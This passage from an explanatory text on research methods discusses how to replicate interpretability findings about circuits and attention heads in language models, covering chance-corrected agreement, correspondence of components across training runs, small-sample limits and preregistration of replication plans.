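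Mahale disagrees that different circuits are interchangeable, because the circuits in the grid were right on different prompts. Mahale measured this with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Two circuits were either both right or both wrong on about 60% of prompts, but kappa was only 0.015, so nearly all of that agreement would be expected even if their errors were unrelated.

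Makou and colleagues report higher agreement, between 78% and 93% in the four larger models, but they don't correct it for chance. Their circuits were right on roughly 86% to 96% of prompts. At those accuracies, two circuits with unrelated errors would agree on about 76% to 92% of prompts. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the circuits work the same way, and kappa might be low here too. The transfer tests are better evidence, but they support the narrower conclusion that the model doesn't use a different mechanism for rare words.

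A low kappa doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ, either, because the signals that replace the rest of the model can also cause errors. Running one circuit twice with different replacements would show how much agreement to expect from a single mechanism. The circuits in the two studies also differed in quality. Mahale's smallest circuits, with ten connections, were right only 51% of the time. If the choice is between two names, that is close to guessing, and such circuits could hardly agree except by chance. In Makou and colleagues' four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on its own band.

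Whichever view is right, a single circuit is poor evidence that a particular connection matters. In Makou and colleagues' experiment, only about 1% of the connections unique to one condition appeared in all three circuits extracted for that condition. A claim about a connection should rest on several extracted circuits, most of which contain it.

Makou and colleagues repeated their main tests on subject-verb agreement. Circuits again transferred well between bands, but two patterns from the copying task disappeared. Rare words no longer produced consistently larger circuits, and in four of the five models, circuits for rarer words no longer transferred better to common words than circuits for common words did to rarer ones. In the four larger models, both patterns had looked like general effects of word frequency until the second task showed otherwise.

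### Other training runs and other models

To repeat a finding in another model, a researcher must first decide what would count as the same finding. Suppose head 2 in layer 4 links adjectives to their nouns. Training the model again from different random weights gives no reason to expect the same of the new head 2, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Trott (2025), in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, lists five ways in which components of two models could still correspond:

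- **Function:** removing them changes the models' behavior in the same way.
- **Position:** they sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- **Development:** they appear at the same point in training.
- **Relations:** they work with similar components, such as a head that reads the output of another kind of head.
- **Configuration:** they occupy similar regions in the space of possible weights.

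A finding can hold in one of these ways and fail in another. Trott's *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* covers nine training runs of each of four Pythia models. The heads that attend to the preceding token consistently emerged after roughly a thousand steps, or about two billion tokens, but not in the same places. A claim that these heads appear early in training would therefore have replicated, even though a claim that they appear in a particular layer might not have.

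Trott also found that the strongest such head attends more to the preceding token in larger models. Part of this increase may come from searching more heads. The smallest model has 24 heads and the largest 384, and the highest of 384 values will usually exceed the highest of 24 even if both sets come from the same distribution. Comparing the average head, or the best head in random groups of 24, would remove this advantage. The measure also records only where a head attends, not what the model uses the head for.

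To compare positions across models with different numbers of layers, a researcher can convert each layer to a relative depth. Layer 14 of 32 is 44% of the way through, which corresponds to layer 10 or 11 of 24. The width of the predicted range matters, because a location picked at random will fall in the middle third of the model a third of the time.

The number of models limits the claim more than the number of prompts does. If a pattern appears in all three training runs examined, then at 95% confidence up to 63% of runs could still lack it. That figure falls to 28% if the pattern appears in nine out of nine runs, and to 5% if it appears in 59 out of 59. These figures assume that the runs are sampled at random from the population the claim covers. Models from the same family usually share their training data and design, so finding the pattern in all of them is weaker evidence about other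 families.

### Fixing the plan before the repetition

A researcher who is free to adjust the details when repeating an analysis can usually find some version of the original result. Preregistration removes that freedom by having the researcher write down the hypothesis, the data, the analysis and what result would count as success, in a dated plan, before running anything. Mahale did this in a public code repository before the main run, drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each outcome, and recorded every later departure from the plan.

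Preregistration doesn't ensure that the planned measure is a good one. In one of Mahale's planned tests, the circuits' statements differed more than their answers to the prompts did, by well over the required margin. When circuit size was held fixed, the difference fell short of that margin at six of the ten sizes. Mahale reported both results, so readers can see which one was planned and why it misleads.

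A replication plan for a localization claim has to fix at least the following:

1. **The location, or the rule for finding it.** In the same model, the plan should name the layer or heads and keep any trained probe unchanged. In a new training run, where the old head numbers mean nothing, it should give the rule that will pick the heads, and score them on prompts that the rule hasn't used.
2. **The metric.** This includes how to replace removed activations and exactly what stays switched on. Makou and colleagues tested the connections common to all five conditions in two ways. Keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, instead of only the selected connections, raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points.
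3. **The threshold.** The plan should give the size of the circuit or the number of heads, how to break ties, and how large an effect has to be to count.
4. **The prompts.** It should list the templates, the number of prompts from each, and the reasons for excluding any.

How researchers break ties in a ranking can change how similar two models appear. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) compared the top ten attention heads of two models trained to choose the next step in a proof. The models shared many of these heads when the researchers broke ties by a fixed rule, but far fewer when they broke ties at random. A rule that always takes the lowest-numbered tied head, for example, can make two models appear to share heads only because their heads are numbered the same way.

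The plan should also allow for inflation in the original score. In the earlier search through 32 layers, the one informative layer had a true accuracy of 0.60, but its measured accuracy averaged 0.63 when it passed the corrected threshold. A researcher who took 0.63 as the true accuracy would calculate that 89 new prompts give an 80% chance of confirming that the layer beats guessing, in a one-sided test at the 5% level. The real chance would be about 60%, and reaching 80% would take 153 prompts. A failed replication with 89 prompts would therefore be weak evidence that the layer is uninformative.

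A dated plan is less convincing for a study of a language model than for a drug trial. The model and the program that generates the prompts are often public, so anyone can run the analysis privately and register the plan afterward. A researcher can make the plan more convincing by committing to data that don't exist yet. For example, the prompts could depend on a random number that someone else will publish after the registration date, or the test could use a model that its developer hasn't yet trained.
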